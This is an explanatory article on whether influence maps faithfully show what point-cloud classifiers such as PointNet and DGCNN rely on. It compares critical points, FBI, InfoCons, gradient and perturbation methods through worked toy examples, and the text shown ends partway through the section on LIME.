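# Whether influence maps can be trusted to explain what point-cloud classifiers rely on

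## Point-cloud classifiers and what an influence map claims

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, most often on the surface of an object. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, and software can also make them by sampling the surface of a computer-designed shape. A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a point cloud and returns a label for the object, such as chair, airplane or cup. An influence map gives every input point a score for how much the classifier's decision depends on it.

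Researchers use influence maps to find out why a classifier fails. Much of the demand comes from applications like autonomous driving, where a wrong label can do harm. Whether the maps can be trusted to explain failures depends on what their scores measure, which depends on how the classifiers work.

### A set has no first point

*A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran, 2026) defines a point cloud as a set of N coordinate triples (x, y, z), to which a sensor may add colour or the direction of the surface. The data doesn't record which points are neighbours on the surface. A computer has to store the points in some order, but changing that order doesn't change the object they describe. N points can be listed in N! orders, and a classifier should give all of them the same label.

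*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) compares several ways to make a network's output independent of the order of the points. Sorting the points is unreliable because a tiny displacement can move a point far along the sorted list, and no ordering avoids this in general. A recurrent network trained on shuffled lists can learn to ignore the order of a few dozen items, but not thousands. The remaining option is a symmetric function, such as a sum or a maximum, whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs.

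Accuracy varied widely on ModelNet40, a collection of shapes in 40 classes. A plain network given the points as an unsorted list classified 24.2% of the test shapes correctly, and one given a sorted list classified 45.0% correctly. A recurrent network reached 78.5%. Among the symmetric functions, an attention-weighted sum reached 83.0%, an average 83.8% and a maximum 87.1%.

### PointNet, step by step

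The network that came out of this comparison, also named PointNet, computes

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\gamma\Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\Big).$$

Here h is a small network that PointNet applies to every point separately, with the same weights each time. It turns a point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, one for each feature channel, through layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units. At this stage, a point's features therefore depend only on its own coordinates.

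Next, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each channel across all points. For a cloud of 1,024 points, this reduces about a million numbers to a single vector of 1,024, called the global feature. The final classifying layers, γ in the formula, receive only this vector. They have 512 and 256 units, followed by one output score per class.

A small example with two channels and four points shows the effect of the maximum. Let A and B lie close together on the handle of a cup, and C and D on its wall. Suppose h gives (0.90, 0.10) at A, (0.89, 0.10) at B, (0.10, 0.70) at C and (0.20, 0.30) at D. The global feature is then (0.90, 0.70), with the first number from A and the second from C. A and C are the critical points of this cloud, the points that supply at least one maximum. If the score for "cup" is twice the first number plus the second, it is 2.50, and B and D contribute nothing to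 it.

The full PointNet also has two small alignment networks, which multiply the coordinates and the intermediate features by matrices to bring objects into a standard pose. They raise accuracy on ModelNet40 from 87.1% to 89.2%. Because each matrix is computed from the whole cloud, a point's features no longer depend only on its own coordinates.

### Designs that mix neighbours

Later designs deliberately compromise it much further, because a network that processes points one at a time misses local detail. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) chooses a well-spread subset of points as centres, gathers the points within a fixed radius of each centre, and runs a small PointNet on every group. This produces a shorter list of centres, each with features that describe its neighbourhood, and the network repeats the procedure on that list.

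*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presents DGCNN, a network that keeps all the points. It computes a point's new features from the point's own features and their differences from those of its 20 nearest neighbours, then takes a maximum over the neighbours. It does this four times, each time finding the neighbours again by similarity of features rather than distance in space. In the deeper layers, the legs of a table end up close together even though they are far apart in space. A point's features can draw on up to about 20 points after one layer and about 400 after two. After three layers, this upper limit exceeds the size of a 1,024-point cloud.

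Transformers mix points through self-attention, which builds each new feature vector as a weighted combination of others. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) designed attention layers specifically for point clouds in *Point Transformer*. *Transfer Learning with Point Transformers* (2024) points out that self-attention suits point clouds because it treats its input as a set. Some transformers work on small patches of points instead of single points. Point-BERT, which Kamal and colleagues describe in their survey, gives the transformer one token per patch.

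This makes it unclear which point a feature describes. In plain PointNet the vector at point B describes B, but in DGCNN it summarises a region, possibly a scattered one, so an important vector at B does not show that B itself is important. In *InfoCons*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a mask to pick out the important point features. The mask gave a usable ranking on PointNet, but on networks that group points, such as PointNet++, it marked nearly every point as important. They attribute this to each point's features being entangled with those of its neighbours.

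### The test objects

Three datasets recur in the experiments. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed shapes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from the surface of each shape and scale them to fit a unit sphere. The shapes are complete, noise-free, and isolated.

ModelNet-C is a corrupted copy of the test shapes. Ren, Pan and Liu (2022), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*, applied seven corruptions at five severities each, and their rules forbid training on the same corruptions. (ModelNet40-C, from *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022), is a different benchmark.) The accuracies below are averages over the five severities. On clean shapes, PointNet's accuracy is 0.907 and DGCNN's is 0.926.

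| Corruption | Mildest to severest setting | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: stretches each axis at random | factor up to 1.6, to factor up to 2 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| Jitter: adds Gaussian noise to coordinates | standard deviation 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| Drop global: deletes random points | 25% to 75% of points | 0.876 | 0.752 |
| Drop local: deletes clusters | 100 to 500 points | 0.778 | 0.793 |
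| Add global: scatters stray points in the unit sphere | 10 to 50 points | 0.121 | 0.705 |
| Add local: adds clusters near the surface | 100 to 500 points | 0.562 | 0.725 |
| Rotate: turns the object about each axis | up to 6°, to up to 30° | 0.591 | 0.785 |

In the PointNet column, deleting up to three quarters of the points barely affects the classifier, while adding a few dozen ruins it. Max-pooling probably explains both results. When a point is deleted, a near-duplicate with almost the same values usually remains, but a stray point away from the surface can supply a new maximum in many channels at once. Training also matters. The PointNet paper by Qi and colleagues reports more than 80% accuracy when a fifth of the points are outliers, for networks trained with outliers.

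ScanObjectNN contains 2,902 real objects in 15 classes, which Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) took from scans of indoor scenes in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, with the holes and noise that scans have. One variant contains the object alone. Another keeps everything inside the object's bounding box, including bits of floor and furniture. The hardest, PB_T50_RS, also shifts, rotates and rescales the box, so that parts of the object fall outside it. *Let Images Give You More* (2022) reports 11,416 training and 2,882 test clouds for this variant. When trained on the matching variant, PointNet scored 79.2% on objects alone, 73.3% with background and 68.2% on the hardest variant. When trained on ModelNet40, it scored only 42.3% on the real objects, even without background.

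Accuracy has since risen a great deal. The best results in the survey by Kamal and colleagues are 96.6% on ModelNet40 and 96.1% on ScanObjectNN, both from OmniVec, a 2023 network that also learns from other kinds of data. Work on influence maps has stayed closer to the older designs. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) compared methods on four networks, including PointNet and DGCNN. The newest of the four dates from 2022. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to eight networks, including some that use self-attention.

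### Four meanings of "relies on"

An influence map takes a trained network, a cloud of N points and usually a class, and returns N scores, one per point. Papers tend to display the scores as colours on the object, with red for high and blue for low. Gupta, Watson and Yin (2020), in *3D Point Cloud Feature Explanations Using Gradient-Based Methods*, made some of the first such maps for 3D networks, and concluded from one of them that the handle and the shape of a cup are important for its classification. That network worked on voxels, small cubes in a grid, rather than on points. Levi and Gilboa give a similar example for point clouds, with high scores on the handle of a cup and along the top of a monitor.

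Such a picture can easily lead to the claim that the network recognised the cup by its handle, or that it relies on the handle. "Relies on" can mean at least four things here, and the toy cup is enough to distinguish them. The cup's score was 2.50. The "nudge" column shows how much that score changes when a small movement raises both of a point's channel values by 0.005.

| Point | Channel values | Nudge | Change if absent | Score from this point alone |
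|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (handle) | 0.90, 0.10 | +0.010 | −0.02 | 1.90 |
| B (handle) | 0.89, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.88 |
| C (wall) | 0.10, 0.70 | +0.005 | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| D (wall) | 0.20, 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

One possible meaning is that the output would change if the point moved slightly. A gradient measures this, and it is the score that Gupta and colleagues start from. By this standard, A matters twice as much as C, and the handle ranks as most important.

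Another claim is that the output would change if the point were absent, and this reverses the ranking. Without A, the first channel falls only to 0.89, the value from B, and the score drops by 0.02. Without C, the second channel falls to 0.30, and the score drops by 0.40, so the wall point C matters twenty times as much as A. Yet removing A and B together lowers the score by 1.40, far more than the two separate losses combined, and a map that scores each point individually cannot show this joint effect.

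"Relies on" can also mean that the point alone would be enough. Moving B a little or removing it has no effect, but B by itself produces 1.88, nearly as much as A. Levi and Gilboa draw a related distinction between a point's potential to contribute, which they say their method measures, and its actual contribution in a given sample of the surface. Sufficiency can mislead, however, because a classifier returns some label for any input. Li and colleagues report that when all 1,024 points sit at the origin, PointNet labels the result "guitar" with 99.2% certainty. A single location is in this sense enough for a guitar, but that does not explain how PointNet recognises guitars.

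Finally, the statement can mean that the handle ought to decide the label. No column of the table bears on this. Suppose every cup in the training data had a handle and nothing else did. A network could then depend on handles in all the ways above, and an accurate map would show it, but the network would still fail on a cup without a handle. Which features ought to decide the label is a fact about cups, and establishing it requires some ground truth about the task. Faithfulness, the agreement between a map and what the model actually uses, is a separate matter. The two are easy to confuse because a person would also expect the handle to be bright.

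### Why photographs are easier

The background of a photograph offers a rough check on an influence map. If the map for a picture of a boat highlights the water, a viewer can tell that either the map or the classifier has gone wrong. Li and colleagues note that images often have a clear boundary between the object and unimportant background pixels, while point clouds typically have none. In ModelNet40, every point lies on the object, so any map will highlight some part of it, and a viewer can usually think of a reason why that part should matter.

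The ScanObjectNN variants with background are the exception, though even there the background isn't clearly irrelevant. Uy and colleagues observe that laptops often sit on desks, so a piece of desk may be good evidence for a laptop. In their experiments, however, five of the six networks did worse on objects with background than on the objects alone, and the sixth, PointCNN, did slightly better.

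Redundancy among the points makes the problem worse. When half the points were missing, PointNet's accuracy fell by 2.4% or 3.8%, depending on how Qi and colleagues chose the points to keep. A version of PointNet++ trained with points randomly deleted lost less than 1% between 1,024 points and 256. DGCNN is less tolerant, and Wang and colleagues saw its accuracy fall steeply below 512 points, but even it can lose half the cloud before that happens. Removing most single points would therefore not change the decision, and a map that scored each point by the effect of removing it would be close to blank. To avoid this, a map has to divide credit among near-duplicate points. The toy network's output doesn't determine whether A should get all the credit for the handle or share it equally with B.

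## Scores read from inside the network

The fastest influence maps to compute need only the single forward pass that produces the label. Just before max-pooling, PointNet has a table of numbers with one row per point and one column per feature channel, and these methods turn each row into a score for that point. They don't compute gradients or alter the cloud. On DGCNN, Li and colleagues measured about 0.01 seconds per cloud for such a map, compared with 0.05 seconds for one gradient pass.

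### Critical points and PointNet's theorem

The oldest of these scores has only two values: a point is critical or it isn't. Qi and colleagues introduced the idea with a theorem. Take a cloud S and a network with F channels, and let u_k be the largest value of channel k at any point of S. The theorem states that every S has a critical set C_S of at most F points and a larger bounding set N_S such that

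$$f(T)=f(S)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \mathcal{C}_S\subseteq T\subseteq \mathcal{N}_S .$$

The proof starts by choosing, for each channel k, a point of S that attains the maximum u_k. These points form C_S, which has at most F points because there are F channels. Any cloud that contains C_S reaches at least u_k in every channel. N_S is the set of all locations in space whose value in each channel k is at most u_k, so points from N_S can't raise any channel above u_k. Any cloud that contains C_S and lies within N_S therefore has the same global feature as S, and that feature is the only input to the final classifying layers.

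In the toy cup, whose global feature was (0.90, 0.70), the critical set is A and C. Those two points alone still score 2.50 for "cup". Adding a thousand more points, even ones that don't lie on the cup, leaves the score unchanged as long as none of them exceeds 0.90 in the first channel or 0.70 in the second.

Qi and colleagues drew N_S for real shapes by passing all the points in a cube of edge length 2 through a trained network and keeping those that met the condition. The critical sets looked roughly like skeletons of the objects. They did the same for shapes from outside the training classes, such as a teapot, a rabbit and a human body. The bounding shapes for these new objects had more flat surfaces than they should, which Qi and colleagues attribute to training mostly on man-made objects.

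Critical points matter much less for the label than for the exact global feature. The theorem establishes that the critical set is enough to reproduce the global feature, but not that the network needs any particular point in the set. The toy cup still scores 2.08 without both A and C, because B and D take their place. Real networks behave similarly. Randomly deleting half of a cloud deletes, on average, half of its critical points, yet PointNet loses little accuracy. In *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification*, Meyer and Reitmann (2026) trained a PointNet on 1,024 points. It still classified 87.88% of clouds correctly when given 128 points, but only 18.68% when given 16.

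The proof also requires h to depend only on a point's own coordinates. The full PointNet violates this condition because it has two alignment networks, each with its own 1,024-channel max-pooling. A point that supplies no maximum in the main pooling may supply one there, and deleting it then changes the alignment matrix and every other point's features. The theorem holds again if the critical set also includes the points that supply the maxima in those two poolings, but the bound then rises to 3,072 points, three times the size of the usual cloud.

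DGCNN fits even less well. Deleting a point changes its neighbours' features, and the version that Li and colleagues tested passes on both the maximum and the average over all points. Every point contributes to the average, so no small subset is guaranteed to reproduce it.

### Counting the channels a point wins

In *Adaptive Hierarchical Down-Sampling for Point Cloud Classification*, Nezhadarya, Taghavi and colleagues (2019) objected that the critical label treats a point that supplies the largest value in two channels the same as one that does so in ten. They were designing a layer that thins out a cloud inside a network by keeping its critical points. A weighted version of the layer repeats each point once for every channel where it supplies the largest value, which makes points that do so in many channels more likely to be kept.

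Levi and Gilboa (2023), in *Critical Points ++*, made the count itself an influence score. For a point j it is

$$C^{++}(j)=\big|\{k : h_k(x_j)=\max_n h_k(x_n)\}\big| ,$$

with one winner per channel. A point is critical if its count is above zero.

The number of channels in which a point has the peak value can vary greatly between points. To run PointNet on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, Meyer and Reitmann put a 1,024-channel layer of the kind Nezhadarya and colleagues designed in front of it. From clouds of 1,024 points, the layer kept only 40 to 60 distinct points, so each had the peak value in 17 to 26 channels on average. Meyer and Reitmann explain that a prominent landmark such as a wingtip can have the peak value in many channels at once. These numbers come from a filter trained in front of the classifier, but the classifier's own pooling layer works in the same way.

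There is little evidence that frequent winners are better points to keep. When Nezhadarya and colleagues kept a quarter of the points, their network reached 92.33% on ModelNet40 with critical points, 92.41% with the weighted version and 91.47% with randomly chosen points. Meyer and Reitmann report 88.36% for their pipeline, while a PointNet they trained on 64 random points reached 89.01%. Neither result cleanly tests the score, because a network trained on thinned clouds can adapt to whatever points it gets. Still, if a few winners carried most of the information about an object, one would expect a larger gap between selected and random points.

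The count also ignores the margin by which a point wins a channel, which matters when that point is removed. In the toy cup, A and C win one channel each, but A beats B by 0.01 and C beats D by 0.40, so losing C has twenty times the effect. Levi and Gilboa acknowledge a related limitation: the count does not distinguish the second most influential feature from the least significant one.

### Feature Based Interpretability

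In 2024 the same two researchers proposed Feature Based Interpretability, or FBI, as a general method for explaining point-cloud networks. It adds up the absolute values in a point's row of the table:

$$\mathrm{FBI}(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{F}|h_k(x_i)| .$$

FBI takes its values before pooling, so a point doesn't have to win anything to get a high score. For the toy cup, the scores are:

| Point | Channel values | Critical | Channels won | FBI |
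|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (handle) | 0.90, 0.10 | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| B (handle) | 0.89, 0.10 | no | 0 | 0.99 |
| C (wall) | 0.10, 0.70 | yes | 1 | 0.80 |
| D (wall) | 0.20, 0.30 | no | 0 | 0.50 |

The FBI formula, which sums the absolute values of a point's features, is older than its name. *Critical Points ++* also contains it, as a "soft" alternative to the channel count. That was the title of the first version of the 2023 paper, from August of that year, and a later version presents the same line of work as "refocusing". The name "Critical Points++" has caused some confusion because it can mean either the channel count or the sum of absolute values. Li and colleagues use it for a third description, mean-pooling, which averages a point's features. If no feature is negative, the average ranks points exactly as FBI does. If some features are negative, the rankings may differ. For example,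 a point with features 5 and −5 has an FBI of 10 and an average of 0. Anyone comparing published results for "Critical Points++" has to check which formula produced them.

The case for FBI starts from a weakness of gradients. In PointNet without alignment networks, the gradient of a class score with respect to point i is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{k\,:\,i\text{ wins }k}\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial u_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

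A point's gradient is a sum over the channels it wins, so a point that wins none has zero gradient. F channels have at most F winners, so at least N − F of the N points have zero gradient, and a gradient map leaves them blank.

This is correct, but at the usual size of 1,024 points and 1,024 channels, N − F is 0, so the bound allows every point to have a nonzero gradient. It guarantees zeros only for larger clouds, such as at least 8,976 in a cloud of 10,000 points. Yet the maps in the 2024 paper do show many points with little or no gradient. The reason must be that many channels take their maximum from the same points. If only W different points supply a maximum, at least N − W gradients are zero. With the 40 to 60 such points that Meyer and Reitmann counted, that would be 964 to 984 points out of 1,024, or about 95% of the cloud. How blank a gradient map looks therefore depends on how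 the trained network distributes its maxima, which one has to measure because the number of channels doesn't determine it.

### Does a good map have to be smooth?

The second part of the case concerns smoothness. Connect every point of a cloud to its nearest neighbours, and suppose that the resulting graph is in one piece and that the cloud has both critical and non-critical points. Then some critical point has a non-critical neighbour. Otherwise one could start at any critical point, step from neighbour to neighbour, and find that the whole cloud was critical. So a map of critical points must jump from 1 to 0 between neighbours somewhere. FBI has no such jump in plain PointNet. There h is continuous, and for any two points

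$$|\mathrm{FBI}(i)-\mathrm{FBI}(j)|\le\sum_{k=1}^{F}|h_k(x_i)-h_k(x_j)| ,$$

which becomes small as the points approach each other. A and B get 1.00 and 0.99 instead of 1 and 0.

Levi and Gilboa hold that an importance measure shouldn't be sensitive to small changes in how the surface is sampled, and that it should vary within the less important regions. The first requirement has some merit, because ModelNet40 clouds are random samples, and another sample of the same cup might contain point B but not point A. A map that depends on which points happened to be sampled is of little use to a reader who wants to know which part of the cup matters.

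But the network's output for this cloud depends on A and not on B. Moving B slightly changes nothing, so its gradient is correctly zero. If the classifier's dependence on its input is jagged, a smooth map of that dependence is wrong somewhere. Smoothness isn't evidence of faithfulness either. A map that colours each point by its distance from the object's centre is smooth, varies everywhere and barely changes under resampling, but it contains no information about the network. FBI needs other support, such as the deletion tests reported in its paper.

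### Potential and actual contribution

Levi and Gilboa describe FBI as a measure of potential, not actual, contribution, which is a more modest claim than the term "influence map" suggests. The 2023 paper notes that the channel count treats outliers with no influence on the classification as unimportant. It then introduces the soft score, which deliberately scores these points too, for applications, including explanation, where one wants to examine all the points.

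FBI measures a point's "potential" in a fairly exact sense, because it scores each point as if it were the only one in the cloud. PointNet's layers set negative values to zero, so its channel values are never negative. In a cloud of one point, that point would supply the maximum in every channel, and its FBI score would be the sum of the entries of the global feature.

Adding a fifth point, E, to the toy cup shows how far this score can be from actual contribution. E has channel values of 0.89 and 0.69, which give it an FBI of 1.58, far above the rest, so a map would show it as the brightest spot on the object. But E does not have the highest value in either channel, and deleting it leaves the score at 2.50. E does matter as a reserve, because removing C lowers the score by 0.01 when E is present and by 0.40 when it is not. Whether that counts as influence depends partly on how the word is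 defined, but a reader who sees the bright spot will probably conclude, wrongly, that the network used E for this decision.

In PointNet without alignment networks, h depends only on a point's coordinates, so FBI does too. After training, each location in space has a fixed score, whatever object is being classified. If a cup and a lamp both have a point at the same location, that point gets the same score on both. An FBI map can therefore show which regions of space produce large features in the network, but it can't explain why the network classified a particular cloud as a cup and not as a lamp.

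The alignment networks weaken this result because they make each point's features depend on the whole cloud. In DGCNN, a point's features also depend on its neighbours, so two objects with a point at the same location will usually get different scores there. On such networks, FBI does respond to the shape of the object, but its scores are ambiguous because each point's features include information from other points.

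### The missing classifier

Li and colleagues object more generally that scores taken from the pooling stage can't fully explain a decision, because they describe the part of the network that produces features and often leave out the classifying layers that follow.

The toy cup's score for "cup" was twice the first channel plus the second. Suppose the network also has a class "bowl", whose score is three times the second channel minus the first. The cloud then scores 2.50 for "cup" and 1.20 for "bowl". Without the handle points A and B, "cup" drops to 1.10 and "bowl" rises to 1.90, which changes the label, so the handle counts for "cup" and against "bowl". FBI gives a single map that isn't tied to any class, so it shows the handle as bright without showing which class it supports. The channel count and the critical set have the same limitation.

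FBI scores can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. If we multiply the second channel by 10 and divide the weights that later layers give it by 10, the network's outputs stay the same for every possible input. But the FBI scores of A, B, C and D become 1.90, 1.89, 7.10 and 3.20, so the wall replaces the handle as the part of the cup rated most important. The channel count doesn't change, because rescaling a channel doesn't affect which point has the highest value in it. Batch normalisation, which PointNet uses to keep channels on a comparable scale, makes such extremes less likely in practice. But each channel's scale is still learned in training, and it need not match the channel's weight in the decision.

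### InfoCons: learning what the classifier needs

InfoCons, the method of Li and colleagues, brings the classifying layers back in. It uses the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a compressed version of some data that still predicts a target. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a cloud x, a label y and a subset C of the cloud, the aim is to find

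$$\max_{C}\; I(C,y)-\beta\, I(x,C).$$

The first term rewards a subset of points for predicting the label, the second penalises it for carrying much information about the cloud, and β sets their relative weight. When many points are near-duplicates, a few of them should be enough to predict the label.

Neither term is practical to compute directly, so the method works on features instead of points. It takes the features z at some intermediate layer of the trained classifier. A small attention network reads them and returns a mask m with values between 0 and 1, one for every point and channel. The method then mixes the features with random noise ε,

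$$\hat z = m\odot z+(1-m)\odot\varepsilon ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A feature with mask value 1 passes unchanged. One with mask value 0 gives way to noise that has the mean and spread of the network's real features. The altered features continue through the rest of the classifier, and training adjusts only the attention network. It minimises the classification error plus β times a penalty for keeping the features distinguishable from noise. A point's final score is the average of its mask values across channels.

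Li and colleagues added the noise because their simpler mask had failed on networks that group points. In these networks, each feature mixes information about a point and its neighbours, so erasing it removes both. The classifier's performance then drops so much that the mask cannot discard any features. Noise of a typical size does less damage, but the mask still scores a vector that summarises a region, and the formula has no term that separates the point from the region.

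Once trained, InfoCons needs only one forward pass, and the classifying layers have already influenced what the mask keeps. This answers only half of the objection because the attention network receives features but no class, so a user still can't request separate maps for "cup" and "bowl".

The label used in training also matters. The paper describes y as the model's decision when presenting the method, but as the target label in the background to its derivation. The two differ only when the classifier is wrong, which is when people most want an explanation. In those cases, a mask trained towards the true label would learn to keep the evidence for the right answer and could suppress whatever misled the classifier.

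In one of the paper's examples, the classifier mistook a bench for a sofa, and InfoCons ranked the object's outline highest and its seat lowest. The paper interprets this as the network responding to a sofa-like outline, while the seat is common to both classes and doesn't help distinguish them. That explanation is sensible, but if the seat had ranked highest, someone could have given an equally sensible explanation about soft seats.

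The method risks confusing plausibility with faithfulness to some extent, because it looks for subsets that are both faithful and "conceptually coherent", meaning that they form parts a person would recognise. Plausibility is agreement with what a person expects to matter, and it can't count as evidence of faithfulness when the method selects for it. The choice of settings raises the same worry. Li and colleagues tuned β by looking for high variance among the scores together with high accuracy, and they chose the intermediate layer by hand for each of eight networks. For one of these, the transformer PCT, they show cases where changing β or the size of the attention network never produced a meaningful part. For networks that keep only 64 or 256 positions at the chosen layer, they fill in the remaining points by interpolating between the three nearest positions, so some of the smoothness of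 those maps comes from the interpolation.

### Where feature size fails as a guide

Li and colleagues also used the simpler mask to check whether large features mark important points, the assumption behind FBI. On PointNet, average feature size and mask score agreed, ranking three example points in the same order. On PointNet++, the points with the largest features were not the ones Li and colleagues thought should be critical.

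Three points and a judgement by eye would be weak evidence alone, but the deletion tests support the same conclusion. On PointNet++, accuracy fell rapidly when the points with the lowest feature-size scores were deleted first, so the score had ranked important points as unimportant.

The paper's explanation is sparsity. In PointNet, 62.30% of the feature values at the examined layer are exactly zero, so a large total means that a point responds in channels where most others don't. In PointNet++, only 2.31% are zero. Sparsity can't be the full explanation, because DGCNN and two transformers in the same comparison have 0.00% zeros, yet Li and colleagues single out only PointNet++ as abnormal. The choice of layer may be part of the reason. They examined PointNet++ after its first stage, where it has 512 centres with 128 channels each, and two more stages follow before the network has a global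 feature. FBI's rationale applies to features that go straight into the final pooling, where a large value has a good chance of being the maximum. When two stages remain, later layers may scale down a large value.

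## Scores obtained by changing the input

The scores in the previous section come from the features and mostly leave out the classifying layers. The methods in this section treat the whole network as a function. They change the cloud, run the network, and measure how a class's score changes. Rescaling a channel inside the network can't affect the result, because these methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Their changes to the cloud range from moving one point slightly to removing half the object.

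To compare them, suppose a network with three channels gives four points the features A (5, 1, 0), B (4.9, 2, 0), C (0, 1.9, 1) and D (0, 0, 0.9). Max-pooling keeps (5, 2, 1). The score of the class in question is the first channel plus twice the third, or 7. The second channel matters only for other classes.

A, B and C each have the highest value in one channel, which makes them critical points. FBI, which adds up a point's features, scores A at 6, B at 6.9, C at 2.9 and D at 0.9. B ranks first, although 2 of its 6.9 comes from a channel that this class doesn't use.

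Some methods also require the points' positions. Let A and B lie 0.25 from the centre of the cloud, and C and D lie 1 from it. Suppose that as a point moves inwards, its features shrink in proportion to its distance from the centre, reaching zero there.

### Gradients

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which measures the effect of moving each point a tiny distance. The gradient has three numbers per point, one for each coordinate, and a map can show the length of this vector. The example only considers movement towards or away from the centre. A's contribution falls from 5 to 0 over a distance of 0.25, a slope of 20. C's falls from 2 to 0 over a distance of 1, a slope of 2. B and D have a slope of 0 because a small movement doesn't make them win a channel that the class uses.

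Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn (2022) observed this sparseness in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations*, where plain gradients marked only a handful of points as relevant. Their method takes gradients with respect to the final features instead of the coordinates, averages them over all points to get one weight per channel, and scores each point by the weighted sum of its features. This is close to FBI, but it also uses the classifier. In the example, the channel weights are 0.25, 0 and 0.5, so the second channel drops out. The four points score 1.25, 1.225, 0.5 and 0.45, and B falls just behind A.

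Gradients have another weakness, unrelated to pooling. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 rather than 0 only because of the input.

### Integrated gradients

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path. It starts from a reference input x′, which stands for the absence of evidence, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The score of coordinate i is

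$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt ,$$

where F is the network's output. A point's score is the sum over its three coordinates. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The scores of all coordinates add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so the map divides up the whole difference between the object and the reference.

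If the reference is a cloud with every point at the centre, the path runs through increasingly large copies of the object. In the example, the slopes stay at 20 and 2 along the whole path, so A gets 20 × 0.25 = 5 and C gets 2 × 1 = 2, which add up to 7, as they should. B and D still get zero. Integrated gradients handle flat stretches of the function but not redundancy. A's value exceeds B's in the first channel at every size of the object, so B gets no score even though it could replace A almost perfectly.

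Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Point Cloud Classifiers by Curvature Smoothing*, applied the idea to point clouds with a different reference. Their algorithm gradually flattens edges and corners until a closed shape becomes roughly a sphere. They then look for a small set of points whose smoothing makes the class score collapse, while smoothing all the other points leaves it high. To make the search more reliable, they average the score over 20 steps between the partly smoothed and the fully smoothed object. Because no points are removed, the method measures how much the network depends on local shape, and a flat tabletop could score low even if the network needed it.

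### PointCloud Saliency Maps

*PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts by defining a point's contribution as the increase in loss when the point is removed. The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the true label a high probability, so a positive contribution means that the point helps the network get the label right.

Removing the points one by one would take a run of the network for each, and trying all combinations would be hopeless. Zheng and colleagues therefore approximate removal by sliding a point towards the centre of the cloud, for which they use the median of each coordinate. If r is the point's distance from the centre and L the loss, a small step δ inwards raises the loss by −(∂L/∂r)δ. They then switch to a rescaled distance ρ = r^(−α), with α > 0. The derivative becomes

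$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \rho}=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\,r^{1+\alpha},$$

and dropping the constant 1/α leaves the score

$$s=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\,r^{1+\alpha}.$$

They set α to 1, which multiplies the slope by r². In the example, with the class score standing in for the loss, A gets 20 × 0.0625 = 1.25 and C gets 2 × 1 = 2. C now ranks above A because it lies further out. B and D get 0. (With the real loss, B could get a score after all, since the loss also depends on rival classes and one of those might use the second channel.)

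The exponent α is hard to justify if the score is meant to estimate the effect of removing a point. If the loss kept rising at the same rate all the way to the centre, moving a point there would raise it by −(∂L/∂r)·r, which is the formula with α = 0. The extra factor of r comes from the change of variable and favours outer points. Zheng and colleagues present the exponent as added flexibility and say that the best α depends on the problem. Li and colleagues criticise the formula for its bias towards outer points. When they compared four networks with very different designs, it highlighted similar clusters in the corners of the objects for all four. Maps that change so little between networks probably show more about the shape of the objects than about the networks.

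Even with α = 0, the estimate can be far off. It would be 5 for A and 2 for C, but removing A lowers the score by only 0.1, because B takes over the first channel as soon as A drops below 4.9, and removing C lowers it by 0.2. The estimate is 50 times too high for A and 10 times too high for C, and it ranks them in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues recognise that one map doesn't capture the dependencies between points, so they delete the highest-scoring points a few at a time and compute a new map after each step. Once A is gone, B has a slope of 19.6 and shows up on the next map. This dependence appears only over the whole deletion sequence, so a reader who looks at the first map alone won't see it.

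The method also scores points against the true label, so it has the same problem with misclassified objects as InfoCons does when trained on true labels. To find out what led to a wrong label, one would have to compute the loss for the label the classifier predicted.

### LIME for point clouds

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, doesn't need gradients at all. It fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and reads the explanation from the simple model. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, adapted it to point clouds as follows:

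1. Choose well-spread centres and group the 1,024 points around them by k-means clustering. Their standard setting is 128 clusters.
2. Make 1,000 altered clouds by dropping random sets of clusters.
3. Run the network on each altered cloud and record its score for the predicted class.
4. Give each altered cloud a weight, which is larger the fewer clusters it has lost.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the score from which clusters are present. Each cluster's coefficient is its influence.

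In the four-point example, if each point is its own cluster and all 16 possible clouds are weighted equally, the coefficients are 2.55, 2.45, 1.1 and 0.9. Each is the average effect of adding that point to a random selection of the others. A adds 5 when B is absent and 0.1 when B is present. Each case occurs half the time, so A's coefficient is 2.55.

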